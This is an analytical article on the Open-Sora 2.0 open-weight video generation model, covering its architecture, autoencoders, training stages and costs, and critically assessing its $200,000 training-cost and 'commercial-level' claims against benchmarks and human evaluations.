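# Open-Sora 2.0 and the claim of commercial-level video generation for $200,000

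## How Open-Sora 2.0 makes a video

Open-Sora 2.0 is an 11-billion-parameter model that generates videos of about five seconds from a text prompt, a still image or both. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. HPC-AI Tech released the model in March 2025. The company, led by the computer scientist Yang You, sells GPU time and software for training large models. In *Open-Sora 2.0*, a technical report the company revised in March 2026, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe "a commercial-level video generation model trained for only $200k". They estimate that comparable models cost five to ten times as much to train.

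Open-Sora is named after OpenAI's Sora, a video model that prompted many imitations after it appeared in February 2024. HPC-AI Tech released Open-Sora 1.0 a month later, 1.1 in April and 1.2 in June. *Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes adding layers to PixArt, an image generator with 580 million parameters, to link each spot in a frame to the same spot in the other frames. This brought the total to 1.1 billion parameters. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 reduced computation by keeping only one frame in three, which made motion worse. Version 1.2 used its own network to compress video in time as well as space, and the company later published another compression network, *OpenSora-VAE-v1.3*. Version 2.0 is ten times larger than 1.2 and starts from a different image generator, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev]. It also stops handling space and time separately, so every part of the clip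 can draw on every other part.

### Compressing the clip

A 129-frame clip lasts a little over five seconds at 24 frames a second. At 768 by 768 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it holds about 228 million numbers. No current generator can work on that many numbers directly with a practical amount of computation, so video models use an autoencoder (often abbreviated VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the grid back into video. The generating model works only on the latent.

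Open-Sora 2.0 uses the autoencoder from HunyuanVideo, an open video model by the Chinese company Tencent. The autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and it stores 16 numbers, called channels, at each point of the resulting grid. It encodes the first frame alone and then each group of four frames together, so a 129-frame clip becomes 1 + 128/4 = 33 latent frames, each 96 points high and 96 wide. The generating model then treats each 2-by-2 patch of points as one unit, called a token, which gives 33 × 48 × 48 = 76,032 tokens for the clip.

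The number of tokens largely determines how much computation the model needs. In self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, the network compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. Raising the resolution from 256 to 768 pixels multiplies the tokens in a 129-frame clip by nine. In the team's measurements, this reduced the training speed of eight GPUs from 3.2 videos a second to 0.08, a factor of 40.

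### From noise to a latent

The generating model is a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise, over many small steps, into a latent that matches the prompt. The first 19 of its 57 layers are dual-stream layers, which process text and video separately, and the other 38 are single-stream layers, which process them together. Two pretrained text encoders encode the prompt for the network. T5-XXL captures complex meaning, and CLIP-Large captures how words relate to visual features. A three-dimensional position code marks each token's place in the clip by time, height and width.

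The team trained the transformer with a method called flow matching. Take the latent of a real clip, X₀, and a block of random noise of the same shape, X₁. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

Xₜ = (1 − t) X₀ + t X₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip and at t = 1 pure noise. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

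L = E [ ‖ f_θ(Xₜ, t, y) − (X₀ − X₁) ‖ ]

Here f_θ is the transformer, θ is its parameters, and y is the condition (the text, the image or both). X₀ − X₁ is the correct direction, which the team calls the velocity. The double bars denote the size of the error, which most versions of flow matching square, and E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

The model trains more often at heavy noise when clips are larger. The team replaces the noise level t with αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), where α grows with the clip's length, height and width. With α = 3, a t of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

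To generate a video, the program starts with a latent of pure noise at t = 1. The transformer predicts the velocity, and the program moves the latent a short way in that direction. It repeats this process, typically 50 times, and then the decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

### FLUX draws the first frame

Given only a text prompt, the default pipeline uses FLUX to generate a still image, which Open-Sora 2.0 then animates as the opening frame of the video. The team chose this order because, during training, moving the model from 256 to 768 pixels went much faster when it had an image to start from. The team guesses that, with the first frame provided, the model mainly has to generate motion, which it had already learned to do at low resolution.

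The autoencoder encodes the still image, and the program attaches the result to the noisy latent as extra channels, along with one more channel that marks the type of task. The team left the image out in 12.5% of training cases so that the model can still work from text alone.

During generation the transformer makes three predictions at each step: one without any condition, one with the image, and one with image and text. The program combines them as

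v = v(∅, ∅) + 3 · [v(∅, image) − v(∅, ∅)] + 7.5 · [v(text, image) − v(∅, image)]

where ∅ marks a missing condition. The two weights differ because a strong pull towards the image freezes the whole clip, while a strong pull towards the text mostly improves the match with the prompt. Even a weight of 3 on the image can cause flicker, so after the first ten steps the program lowers it to 1 on every second step. It also raises the image weight for later frames, which would otherwise drift away from the opening picture.

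FLUX sets the initial composition, lighting and subject's appearance, and HPC-AI Tech's model adds the motion. Any score of the finished video therefore partly reflects FLUX. HPC-AI Tech's download page, *Open-Sora-v2*, lists both networks at 23.8 gigabytes each.

### Video DC-AE and the price of fewer tokens

Since tokens cost so much, the team also built an autoencoder that produces fewer of them. Video DC-AE shrinks height and width 32 times each and time 4 times. Its grid is coarse enough for the transformer to read every point as a token, without patches. A 768-pixel frame becomes 24 by 24 points, and 33 latent frames make 19,008 tokens, a quarter of the earlier count. (The repository guide, *Step by step to train and evaluate an video autoencoder (AE)*, gives a factor of 16, on the assumption that both autoencoders feed patches of the same size. HunyuanVideo's 2-by-2 patches already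 account for four of the sixteen.)

A point that stands for a larger piece of video has to carry more information. The team measures this with an information downsampling ratio:

D_info = (D_T × D_H × D_W × C_in) / C_out

The three D terms on the right are the compression factors for time, height and width, C_in is the number of colour values per pixel (three), and C_out is the number of latent channels. For HunyuanVideo's autoencoder, D_info is 4 × 8 × 8 × 3 / 16 = 48, so each number in the latent represents 48 numbers of raw video. The team found that autoencoders with quite different designs reconstruct video about equally well when their D_info is similar, and it suspects that representing a clip at a given resolution requires some minimum amount of information.

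If so, compressing the grid more requires more channels. In the team's trials, each doubling of the compression in height and width needed four times as many channels to maintain quality. Going from 8 to 32 doubles the compression twice, so 16 channels become 256 and D_info stays at 48. Compressing time 4 times needed no extra channels, possibly because neighbouring frames are so similar. The team trained versions with 256 and 128 channels, and chose the 128-channel one for video generation because it expected the transformer to adapt to it faster. That version's D_info is 96, so the latent of a clip holds half as many numbers as HunyuanVideo's.

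The design extends DC-AE, the image autoencoder from *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models*. The encoder has six blocks. Five of them halve height and width, and the fourth and fifth also halve the time dimension. A deep stack of these steps is hard to train because the error signal doesn't pass back through it well, so DC-AE adds a shortcut around each step. In the video version, the shortcut moves neighbouring pixels, in space and time, into the channel dimension, then averages groups of channels to reach the required number. The block then only has to learn a correction to the shortcut's output. In the decoder, the shortcut does the reverse, copying channels and spreading them back out over space and time.

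Training started from scratch on eight GPUs, using 32-frame clips of 256 by 256 pixels. For the first 250,000 steps, the loss was L₁ + 0.5 L_LPIPS. L₁ is the absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. L_LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's representations of the two, which is closer to what people notice. For another 200,000 steps, the team added 0.05 L_adv, which is based on a score from another network that learns to tell reconstructions from real footage.

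| Autoencoder | Channels | D_info | Tokens per clip | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 16 | 48 | 76,032 | 0.046 | 30.240 | 0.856 |
| Video DC-AE | 128 | 96 | about 19,000 | 0.051 | 30.538 | 0.863 |
| Video DC-AE | 256 | 48 | about 19,000 | 0.049 | 30.777 | 0.872 |

PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and SSIM measures how well local structure is preserved. *Open-Sora 2.0* reports scores for the 128-channel version that are about level with those of HunyuanVideo's autoencoder.

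Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *DC-VideoGen*. On clips from the Panda-70M collection, they measured 35.46 decibels for HunyuanVideo's autoencoder and 31.73 for Video DC-AE, or 34.10 when they cut the video into overlapping tiles and blended the results. They work at the chipmaker Nvidia and recommend a rival autoencoder, but their explanation is plausible. They say Video DC-AE lets information flow both backwards and forwards in time, which helps on clips of the length it trained on but hurts on longer ones. Tiling avoids this problem but causes flicker and blurred seams. The near tie HPC-AI Tech reported is probably most accurate for short clips at low resolution.

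At 768 pixels, the team found that training with Video DC-AE had 5.2 times the throughput and generation was more than 10 times as fast.

### The adaptation that did not converge

A transformer trained on one latent space cannot work with another, so to switch to Video DC-AE, the team kept the transformer's middle layers, replaced its input and output layers with randomly initialized ones, and continued training. The team also trained Video DC-AE to bring its latent space closer to the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image-recognition network, hoping to make the latent space easier to learn. It focused on image-to-video generation because that adapted faster than text-to-video.

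The first round took 17,000 iterations on 160 GPUs, with 20 million samples of up to 33 frames. The second took 8,000 iterations on 2 million longer clips of up to 128 frames. The model quickly recovered the layout and content of scenes, but its videos stayed blurry. Its loss ended at 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the model it started from. The two figures come from different latents, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The team attributes the incomplete convergence to limited computing power. HPC-AI Tech offers the resulting model as a separate download and says it "underperforms the original".

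More computing might have helped, but the team also suspects that the latent itself is part of the problem. It cites a theorem that, under strong assumptions, k times as many channels need k⁵ times as much data. Going from 16 channels to 128 would then take about 33,000 times the data. That figure is too uncertain to budget from, but experiments with images point the same way. *DC-AE 1.5* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) found that additional channels improve an autoencoder's reconstructions but make the generator slower to learn the latent and can make its images worse.

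The model that the $200,000 paid for does not use Video DC-AE, although the team presents it as part of the model's architecture and describes a model "initially trained on HunyuanVideo's VAE and later adapted". For the last and highest-resolution training stage, the team lists 76,032 tokens for its longest clips, which is the count for HunyuanVideo's autoencoder with 2-by-2 patches. Video DC-AE would have produced a quarter as many. The main download contains a file named for HunyuanVideo's autoencoder and none for Video DC-AE. The cost table covers three stages on 224, 192 and 192 GPUs, with no entry for the 160-GPU adaptation. Video DC-AE therefore does not explain the low price, and the $200,000 does not include the computing for the failed adaptation.

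### Later work on the same difficulty

Six months after the release, Chen and colleagues used their own autoencoder to repeat HPC-AI Tech's method on Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba. The method failed for them too, with the output decaying into noise after 20,000 steps. They conjecture that the random new input layer sends the old middle layers signals unlike any they have learned to handle, and that further training then destroys what those layers had learned.

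They fix this by first training the new input layer alone until its output resembles a shrunken copy of the old layer's output. They then train the output layer, with the middle of the network still frozen, and finally adjust the whole network through a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA). Adapting the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 this way took 10 GPU-days on Nvidia's H100 chips. The adapted model ran 7.7 times as fast at 720 by 1,280 pixels and scored 84.83 on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality and prompt-following, compared with 83.73 before. Their autoencoder also has only 32 channels, a quarter of Video DC-AE's, so the transformer has less to learn.

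In *DC-VideoGen*, Chen and colleagues used the same fix to move the small 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 onto Video DC-AE, HPC-AI Tech's autoencoder. The adapted model scored 82.27, close to the original's 83.32, and reached 84.48 with their own autoencoder. Video DC-AE was the weaker of the two autoencoders but usable, and much of the trouble in 2025 seems to have come from how HPC-AI Tech made the switch.

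Others have compressed video further. The model in *FSVideo* (2026) has an autoencoder on the DC-AE pattern that shrinks height and width 64 times each. *GRACE* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) instead keeps Wan 2.1's own encoder, feeds it a reduced copy of the video, and trains a second encoder to supply only what the reduction loses. During training, it checks the second encoder's latent against the inner workings of the frozen transformer to keep the latent in a form the transformer can use. The work took 8.5 GPU-days on H200 chips for the autoencoder and 30 for the transformer, which would cost under $1,900 at the $2 per GPU-hour that HPC-AI Tech assumes in its own accounts. That covers only adapting a model that Alibaba had already paid to train.

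GRACE nearly matches Wan2.1-14B on VBench for image-to-video, scoring 87.90 against 87.92, while using nearly 8 times fewer tokens and running 11.1 times as fast. But in a blind comparison of the visual quality of image-to-video clips, human raters gave 43.6% of their votes to Wan2.1-14B and 23.7% to GRACE, and called the rest even. For text-to-video, they preferred GRACE by 49.4% to 35.3%.

Kim and colleagues also adapted Wan2.1-14B to the Video DC-AE latent, using a later release of Nvidia's method and the same 38.5 GPU-days. The adapted model scored 84.94, about three points below the original. Nvidia's team had found a smaller loss, but on a smaller model and a different task. Better reconstruction did not predict better video in Kim and colleagues' tests either. A plainer version of their own autoencoder reproduced clips more accurately than the final one but led to worse generated videos.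 HPC-AI Tech's released fast model, which never fully converged, had the lowest VBench totals of all the models they compared, at both resolutions and on both tasks.

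## What the $200,000 paid for

The $200,000 is the rent on about 200 GPUs for 20 days. This is the model's final-run cost, the rental price of the computing for the one training run that produced the released model. The development cost adds everything else it took to get the model: data, captions, failed runs, experiments, staff and the parts that other companies had already trained. The title and abstract of *Open-Sora 2.0* give only the sum, but the note under its cost table specifies that the total is for "a single full training run", at an assumed $2 an hour for an H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU.

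| Stage | Task | Resolution | Clips in the pool | Steps | GPUs | GPU-days | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text-to-video | 256 px | 70 million | 85,000 | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 | 54% |
| 2 | Text- and image-to-video | 256 px | 10 million | 13,000 | 192 | 384 | $18,400 | 9% |
| 3 | Text- and image-to-video | 768 px | 5 million | 13,000 | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 | 37% |
| Total | | | | | | 4,160 | $199,600 | 100% |

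The sum is right, since 4,160 GPU-days are 99,840 GPU-hours, which cost $199,680 at $2 each. The three stages lasted 10, 2 and 8 days, which roughly agrees with the team's speed measurements. In the last stage a step takes about 50 seconds, so 13,000 steps take about seven and a half days. The same method gives about seven days for the first stage and one for the second, somewhat less than the table lists.

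The hourly price of $2 is on the low side. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video generation, puts 2026 prices for H100-class GPUs, which are similar to the H200, at $0.0006 to $0.0022 a second, or $2.16 to $7.92 an hour. At those prices the run would cost between $216,000 and $791,000. A customer who books 200 GPUs for three weeks would probably pay near the bottom of that range, and HPC-AI Tech rents out GPUs itself, so $2 is optimistic but not unreasonable.

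The clip counts are the sizes of the pools, not the number of clips the model trained on. At the batch sizes the team lists, the first stage processed between 57 and 228 million clips, depending on their length, and the last between 1.2 and 3.7 million. The model therefore probably never trained on some of the 5 million high-resolution clips.

### Choosing and captioning the clips

HPC-AI Tech's first economy was to train on good clips. Its pipeline starts by discarding broken files and any video that is shorter than 2 seconds, runs at under 16 frames a second, has less than 0.02 bits of data per pixel (a sign of heavy compression) or is more than three times as long on one side as on the other. FFmpeg, a free video tool, then scores how much the picture changes between frames. The pipeline cuts wherever that score jumps, so that each clip is one continuous shot. It splits shots of more than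 8 seconds, drops those of less than 2, and crops away black borders. Five further filters score what remains:

| Filter | What the program measures | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | A small network's rating of the first, middle and last frames, averaged | Unattractive clips |
| Motion | FFmpeg's motion score | Clips that barely move, or move wildly |
| Blur | Edge sharpness in five frames, with a majority vote | Clips with mostly blurred frames |
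| On-screen text | The total area of text boxes detected with confidence above 0.7 | Clips with a lot of text |
| Camera jitter | The average change from one frame to the next | Shaky clips |

The team tightens these filters from stage to stage to get smaller, cleaner pools. It does not publish the cut-off scores, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the same pools. Even after filtering, most clips have only moderate aesthetic scores, between 4.5 and 5.5.

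The idea that better clips make training cheaper comes from PixArt, the image generator behind the first Open-Sora. The Open-Sora team presents it as a hypothesis and reports no comparison run on unfiltered clips. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) offers some support. Training loss for this 30-billion-parameter video model dropped suddenly whenever its developer, the Chinese company StepFun, switched to a better-filtered set of clips. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because clean clips may simply be easier to predict.

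Each clip also needs a caption, since the model learns from pairs of text and video. For the 256-pixel clips, the team prompted LLaVA-Video, an open video-captioning model, to describe the main subjects, their actions, the background, the lighting, the camera movement and the style. For the 768-pixel clips, it paid to use Qwen 2.5 Max, a proprietary model from Alibaba whose captions contained fewer made-up details. Over 70% of the captions are longer than 75 words.

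The team then appends the clip's motion score to its caption. The model learns to connect the score with the amount of movement, so a user can raise or lower the score to get a livelier or calmer video. Other settings also change how much a video moves, but they tend to alter its picture quality or how well it matches the prompt too. The control added almost nothing to the cost, because the filters had already computed the score.

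### Starting from an image model

A video model has to learn what a dog or a street looks like before it can animate one, and it can learn this from still images for much less money than from video. *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on its 30-billion-parameter video model, describes a first stage of training on 1.94 billion image samples with 1,536 GPUs. When Meta skipped that stage and used the same GPU-hours to train on images and video together, the model's images and videos were both noticeably worse. StepFun used 3.8 billion image samples after its smaller model, trained on video from the start, had struggled to learn new concepts.

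HPC-AI Tech skipped the image stage by copying the weights of FLUX.1 [dev]. FLUX is a distilled model, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger or slower one. Distilled models can be awkward to train further, but the team found that this one worked well enough.

FLUX also had to adapt to a new latent space, because it had been trained on that of an image autoencoder, not HunyuanVideo's. Models can adapt to this kind of switch quickly. *ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, another open image model, with that of Wan 2.1. Before the swap, the model's FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, was 12.8. Immediately afterwards its images were meaningless and its FID was 294.3, but this fell to 27.8 after 200 training steps and 13.05 after 1,600. HPC-AI Tech's later attempt to move its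 finished model to Video DC-AE, which has eight times as many channels, went much less smoothly.

### Learning motion at 256 pixels

Low-resolution video took up 63% of the run's computing. The team found that a model can learn how things move at 256 pixels, where training is far cheaper, and learn to produce sharper video later.

HPC-AI Tech does not say what its first stage would have cost at 768 pixels, but its speed measurements allow a rough estimate. Training on the longest clips is 40 times slower at that resolution, so the stage would have cost $4.3 million instead of $107,500. The slowdown for shorter clips varies from 32 to 51 times, which gives a range of about $3.5 million to $5.5 million.

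Other companies also start at low resolution, so not all of that is a saving over what they do. StepFun, too, gave more computing to its low-resolution video stage than to its high-resolution one. The difference is that Open-Sora 2.0 did much less high-resolution training afterwards. It went through fewer than 4 million samples at high resolution, compared with 27.3 million at 544 by 992 for StepFun's Step-Video-T2V and 73.8 million at 768 pixels for Movie Gen, which took most of Movie Gen's computing.

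The team credits image-to-video training with making the step up to 768 pixels much quicker, but gives no figures for how much slower the text-to-video route was.

Efficient use of the hardware mattered less. A common measure of efficiency is the share of a GPU's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. HPC-AI Tech reached at most 38% in the first two stages and 36% in the third. It relied on the H200's large memory, split each long clip across four GPUs, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. An automatic recovery system kept the machines busy more than 99% of the time. These figures are good but not unusual, since StepFun reports 32% and the same 99%. At 32%, training would have cost HPC-AI Tech about a sixth more, or roughly $233,000.

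### What the figure leaves out

The $200,000 does not include the cost of training the components that HPC-AI Tech took from others. Black Forest Labs paid to train FLUX, Tencent paid to train HunyuanVideo's autoencoder, and the two text encoders were also already trained.

The $200,000 does not include the data either. The team names no source for its clips and gives no price for acquiring, storing or filtering them. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a database that grades AI models on openness, lists Open-Sora's weights and code as available but its datasets as unavailable. Anyone who wants to repeat the run has to collect tens of millions of clips first.

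Captioning the clips can also be expensive. Lin and colleagues judged the cost of running a 72-billion-parameter captioning model over tens of millions of clips "prohibitively high", so they used a 7-billion-parameter model for all but their best clips. HPC-AI Tech had 70 million clips to caption in the first stage alone and does not say what that cost.

The $200,000 also excludes the cost of experiments. The team must have tried other learning rates, stage orders and sets of filters before choosing those used in the final run. The failed switch to Video DC-AE also cost extra.

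Staff probably cost more than the GPUs. The team lists 19 people, including two project leaders, who worked on the model throughout. Even at an assumed $5,000 a month each, which is rather low, their pay would have passed $200,000 in a little over two months. The development cost must therefore be several times the cost of the final run, but HPC-AI Tech has published too little to estimate it more precisely.

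But anyone can download FLUX and HunyuanVideo's autoencoder, so a team that wants a video model today doesn't have to pay for them again. The useful number is the cost of building on them, and showing that it can be low is itself a finding. Lin and colleagues' work supports this. They asked whether existing open image models could be turned quickly into video models, and trained an 8-billion-parameter video model in four weeks on 256 AI chips, using clips from academic datasets and free sites such as Pexels.

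The reply works for the borrowed networks, as far as their licences allow, but not for the clips, the captions or the engineers, which the next team has to pay for. It also makes the final-run cost a poor measure of efficiency, because that cost falls as a team inherits more. Kim and colleagues adapted Wan 2.1 to a more compressed latent for under $1,900, but nobody would say they had built a 14-billion-parameter video model for that price.

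### The comparison with other models

HPC-AI Tech says Movie Gen and Step-Video-T2V cost 5 to 10 times as much to train as Open-Sora 2.0. Its estimates, based on public information, are $2.5 million for Movie Gen and $1 million for Step-Video-T2V, which are 12.5 and 5 times Open-Sora 2.0's cost (The Decoder, *Open-Sora 2.0 matches competitive AI video models at 90% lower training costs*).

If anything, the cost estimates for Movie Gen and Step-Video-T2V look low. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a million GPU-hours for Movie Gen, which is $2 million at $2 an hour. The published training schedules also allow a rough estimate, since training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, plus those for attention. If the GPUs ran at about a third of their peak speed, training would have cost $2 million to $5 million for Movie Gen and $1 million to $3 million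 for Step-Video-T2V, depending on clip length. StepFun's batch sizes also imply about 375 machines, or 3,000 GPUs if each machine had the usual eight, and the company mentions more than a month of training. A full month on that many GPUs would cost over $4 million.

So the gap in spending is real and may be wider than HPC-AI Tech claims. But the two larger models are not very comparable to Open-Sora 2.0. Each has 30 billion parameters, nearly three times as many, and was trained from scratch on images as well as video. Both also make longer videos. Movie Gen's clips last up to 16 seconds, and a separate 7-billion-parameter network enlarges them to 1080p. Step-Video-T2V generates up to 204 frames, compared with Open-Sora 2.0's 129, though each of its frames has slightly fewer pixels.

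| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Output | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 11 billion | FLUX | 768 × 768, 5 seconds | 99,840 (H200) | $0.2 million |
| ContentV | 8 billion | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 480p, 5 seconds | about 172,000 (other chips) | not comparable |
| Seaweed-7B | 7 billion | From scratch | 720p | 665,000 (H100) | $1.33 million |
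| Step-Video-T2V | 30 billion | From scratch | 544 × 992, 204 frames | not published | $1 million (HPC-AI Tech's estimate) |
| Movie Gen | 30 billion | From scratch | 768 px, enlarged to 1080p, up to 16 seconds | about 1 million (H100, from the survey) | $2.5 million (HPC-AI Tech's estimate) |

A fairer comparison is with *Seaweed-7B* (2025), from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which was also trying to save money. ByteDance reports using a total of 665,000 H100-hours, 6.7 times what Open-Sora 2.0 used, for a smaller model. The main differences are that ByteDance trained its model from scratch and did more training on video.

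The second difference seems to matter more. Images alone took up 37.5% of Seaweed-7B's pre-training steps. Even if each of those steps had cost as much as a video step, and a borrowed image model had replaced them all, the remaining training would still have cost about $830,000, four times the cost of Open-Sora 2.0. Starting from a strong image model may also reduce the amount of video training needed, so the two savings are hard to separate completely.

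HPC-AI Tech spent less on Open-Sora 2.0 mainly because it started with a finished image model and then trained on far less video, especially at high resolution. Its hardware efficiency was ordinary, and the $200,000 run did not use its new autoencoder. The Decoder compared the model to the "Deepseek moment" in language models, when better training methods let open models catch up at lower cost, but better methods account for only part of the savings here.

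ContentV, which also started from a trained image model, is the closest match to Open-Sora 2.0. Training took about 172,000 chip-hours, for a smaller model at a lower resolution. It ran on neural processing units with less than half the H200's memory, so the hours don't convert directly into dollars. Still, both runs needed only a few hundred chips for less than a month.

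## Whether the model reached commercial level

HPC-AI Tech never defines "commercial level". The closest it comes is to say in *Open-Sora 2.0* that commercial-grade models typically need over 10 billion parameters and around 100 million training samples, which describes their size and training data rather than the videos they produce. The phrase could mean that viewers rate the videos as highly as a paid product's, that the model has comparable features, or that a business may legally use it. In March 2025, the model was probably level with some paid products in viewers' ratings, but not with the best. It had much tighter limits than OpenAI's Sora, and a business probably needs permission from Black Forest Labs to use it.

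### The human preference test

The main evidence on ratings comes from HPC-AI Tech's own test. The team designed 100 prompts, generated one clip per prompt with each model, and asked ten professional evaluators to compare the clips without knowing which model had made them. The evaluators judged visual quality, motion, and how well each clip matched the prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluators preferred Open-Sora 2.0.

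The team reports that Open-Sora 2.0 beat four competitors on at least two of the three criteria. Two are paid products, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha (June 2024) and Luma AI's Ray2 (January 2025). The other two, Tencent's HunyuanVideo (December 2024) and StepFun's Step-Video-T2V (February 2025), have open weights.

A hundred prompts is a small sample. If a model wins 55.6% of comparisons on 100 independent prompts, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 46% to 65%, which includes a 50% tie. The win rate has to reach about 60% before the interval excludes a tie. Using ten evaluators doesn't make the sample ten times larger, because they all judge the same clips, and an unusually good or bad clip affects every vote on it. For comparison, *Video-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, collected 35,196 human ratings, four for each clip.

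The overall pattern is also inconclusive. If Open-Sora 2.0 were exactly as good as each competitor, it would have an even chance of winning at least two of three criteria against any one of them. Its chance of doing so against all four would be 1 in 16 if the comparisons were independent, and it is higher in practice because the same Open-Sora clips appear in every comparison.

But to reach "commercial level", Open-Sora 2.0 only had to match these models. The test is fairly good evidence that it wasn't much worse than them, though only weak evidence that it was better.

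The choice of competitors is a bigger problem. HPC-AI Tech picked the four models and did not include Sora. One of them, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, was already nine months old. In a later ranking of nine models by the annotation firm Rapidata, based on large numbers of pairwise votes, Sora came second. Gen-3 Alpha came sixth, HunyuanVideo seventh and Ray2 last, so a model that matched those three would rank in the lower half.

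### VBench

HPC-AI Tech's other evidence comes from the VBench benchmark. *VBench* (2024) presents it as a response to older automatic scores, which often disagreed with human viewers. Seven of its 16 measures cover quality, such as flicker, smoothness of motion and the look of individual frames. The other nine cover meaning, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions. In the total score, the quality average counts four times as much as the meaning average.

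According to HPC-AI Tech, the gap to Sora on VBench shrank from 4.52 percentage points for Open-Sora 1.2 to 0.69 for Open-Sora 2.0, which also scored higher than HunyuanVideo. The first figure matches the VBench leaderboard, where Sora has 84.28 and Open-Sora 1.2 has 79.76. A gap of 0.69 would give Open-Sora 2.0 a score of 83.59, but neither of its two entries has that score. The 14 March 2025 entry scored 81.71, below HunyuanVideo's 83.24, and the 31 March entry scored 84.34, slightly above Sora.

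Almost all of the difference between the two entries comes from "dynamic degree", which measures how many clips contain substantial movement. It rose from 20.74 to 71.39, while ten of the 16 scores were identical, so the team probably regenerated only some of the clips, with more movement. Open-Sora 2.0 has a setting for the amount of movement, so the model itself may not have changed. The first set of clips was unusually static, and a customer could reasonably prefer the second. Still, a single setting can change the total score by more than the gap that HPC-AI Tech reports.

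Other choices affect the score about as much. VBench's team generated the clips for Sora and HunyuanVideo but only scored those for Open-Sora 2.0, which HPC-AI Tech generated. The 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 scored 84.26 with clips from Alibaba and 83.31 with clips from VBench's team. For the later Wan 2.2, rewriting the prompts before generation raised the score from 82.61 to 84.23.

Small differences on VBench may also not correspond to anything viewers notice. *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined six of VBench's quality measures into a score from 1 to 5 and applied it to 16 newer models. The results ranged only from 3.79 to 4.12. CogVideoX1.5-5B, an open model from November 2024, scored 3.98, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 at 3.86. Human experts who rated the same models' visual quality reversed that order, giving 3.73 to Seedance 2.0 and 2.68 to CogVideoX1.5-5B.

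### How much of the score belongs to FLUX

Several VBench measures depend heavily on what is in the picture, and FLUX can get that right in the first frame, before Open-Sora 2.0 generates any video. The scores fit this explanation. In its second entry, Open-Sora 2.0 scored 77.72 for showing several requested objects together, compared with 68.55 for HunyuanVideo and 70.85 for Sora. It also led HunyuanVideo on aesthetics, by 64.39 to 60.36, but not on technical image quality. A score for the same model using text alone would show how much FLUX contributes.

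Rating the whole pipeline is the right way to judge the product's quality, because users get all of it and don't care which network drew the first frame. But that network may be raising the score, and someone else paid for it, which weakens the claim that $200,000 bought this quality.

The Open-Sora 2.0 program can produce several candidates early in generation, score them on six VBench measures and continue with the best. HPC-AI Tech excluded this technique from its comparisons to keep them fair, according to the 2025 version of its report. Choosing clips by the benchmark's own measures would have raised the model's VBench score whether or not viewers liked the result.

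### An independent test

In *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently tested 12 models, including Open-Sora 2.0. They generated 1,050 clips with each model and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge them. A clip passed if it showed the right objects and action and all the physical effects the researchers had listed for the scene, such as a dropped glass breaking.

| Model | VBench total | PhyWorldBench pass rate |
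|---|---|---|
| Pika 2.0 | not listed | 26.2% |
| Sora | 84.28 | 20.8% |
| Kling 1.6 | 83.40 | 18.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.24 | 18.5% |
| Luma | 83.61 | 18.4% |
| Step-Video-T2V | 81.83 | 17.3% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 81.71, then 84.34 | 17.0% |
| Gen-3 | 82.32 | 13.0% |

Each pass rate is uncertain by a little over two percentage points, and by somewhat more if we account for the prompts being in groups of three about the same scene. Open-Sora 2.0 therefore performs about as well as HunyuanVideo, Luma's model and Step-Video-T2V. It scores about four points above Gen-3 and about four below Sora, and both differences are large enough to take seriously. These results broadly agree with HPC-AI Tech's own test.

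The researchers commented much less favourably on how the videos looked. They found that Open-Sora's output was often low in fidelity or distorted, with warped shapes and jittery, erratic movement. They counted Gen-3 among the most realistic models and described its motion as smooth. A model can get more of the physics right and still make a worse-looking clip, and an advertiser would probably mind warped shapes more than physics errors. These independent findings are evidence against HPC-AI Tech's favourable result on visual quality.

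### Resolution, length and speed

Open-Sora 2.0 fell short of Sora in clip length and resolution. At its public launch in December 2024, Sora offered up to 20 seconds at 1080p on its most expensive plan, compared with Open-Sora 2.0's five seconds at 768 by 768 pixels. A 1080p frame has 3.5 times as many pixels, so at the same frame rate the longest Sora clip would contain about 14 times as many pixels in total.

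Speed matters for a product too. In the 2025 version of its report, HPC-AI Tech says a sample clip made with HunyuanVideo's autoencoder took 1,656 seconds, or nearly 28 minutes. If that was on one GPU, the clip cost about 92 cents at the $2 an hour the team assumes for training. The price is affordable for a finished shot, but the wait is long for anyone who needs to try a prompt ten times. The version with Video DC-AE is faster but makes blurrier videos.

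A company could build a service around the model by adding an upscaler and more GPUs. The weights are only one component of such a service, so comparing them with a finished product is a little unfair, although HPC-AI Tech chose that comparison itself.

### How far the standard has moved

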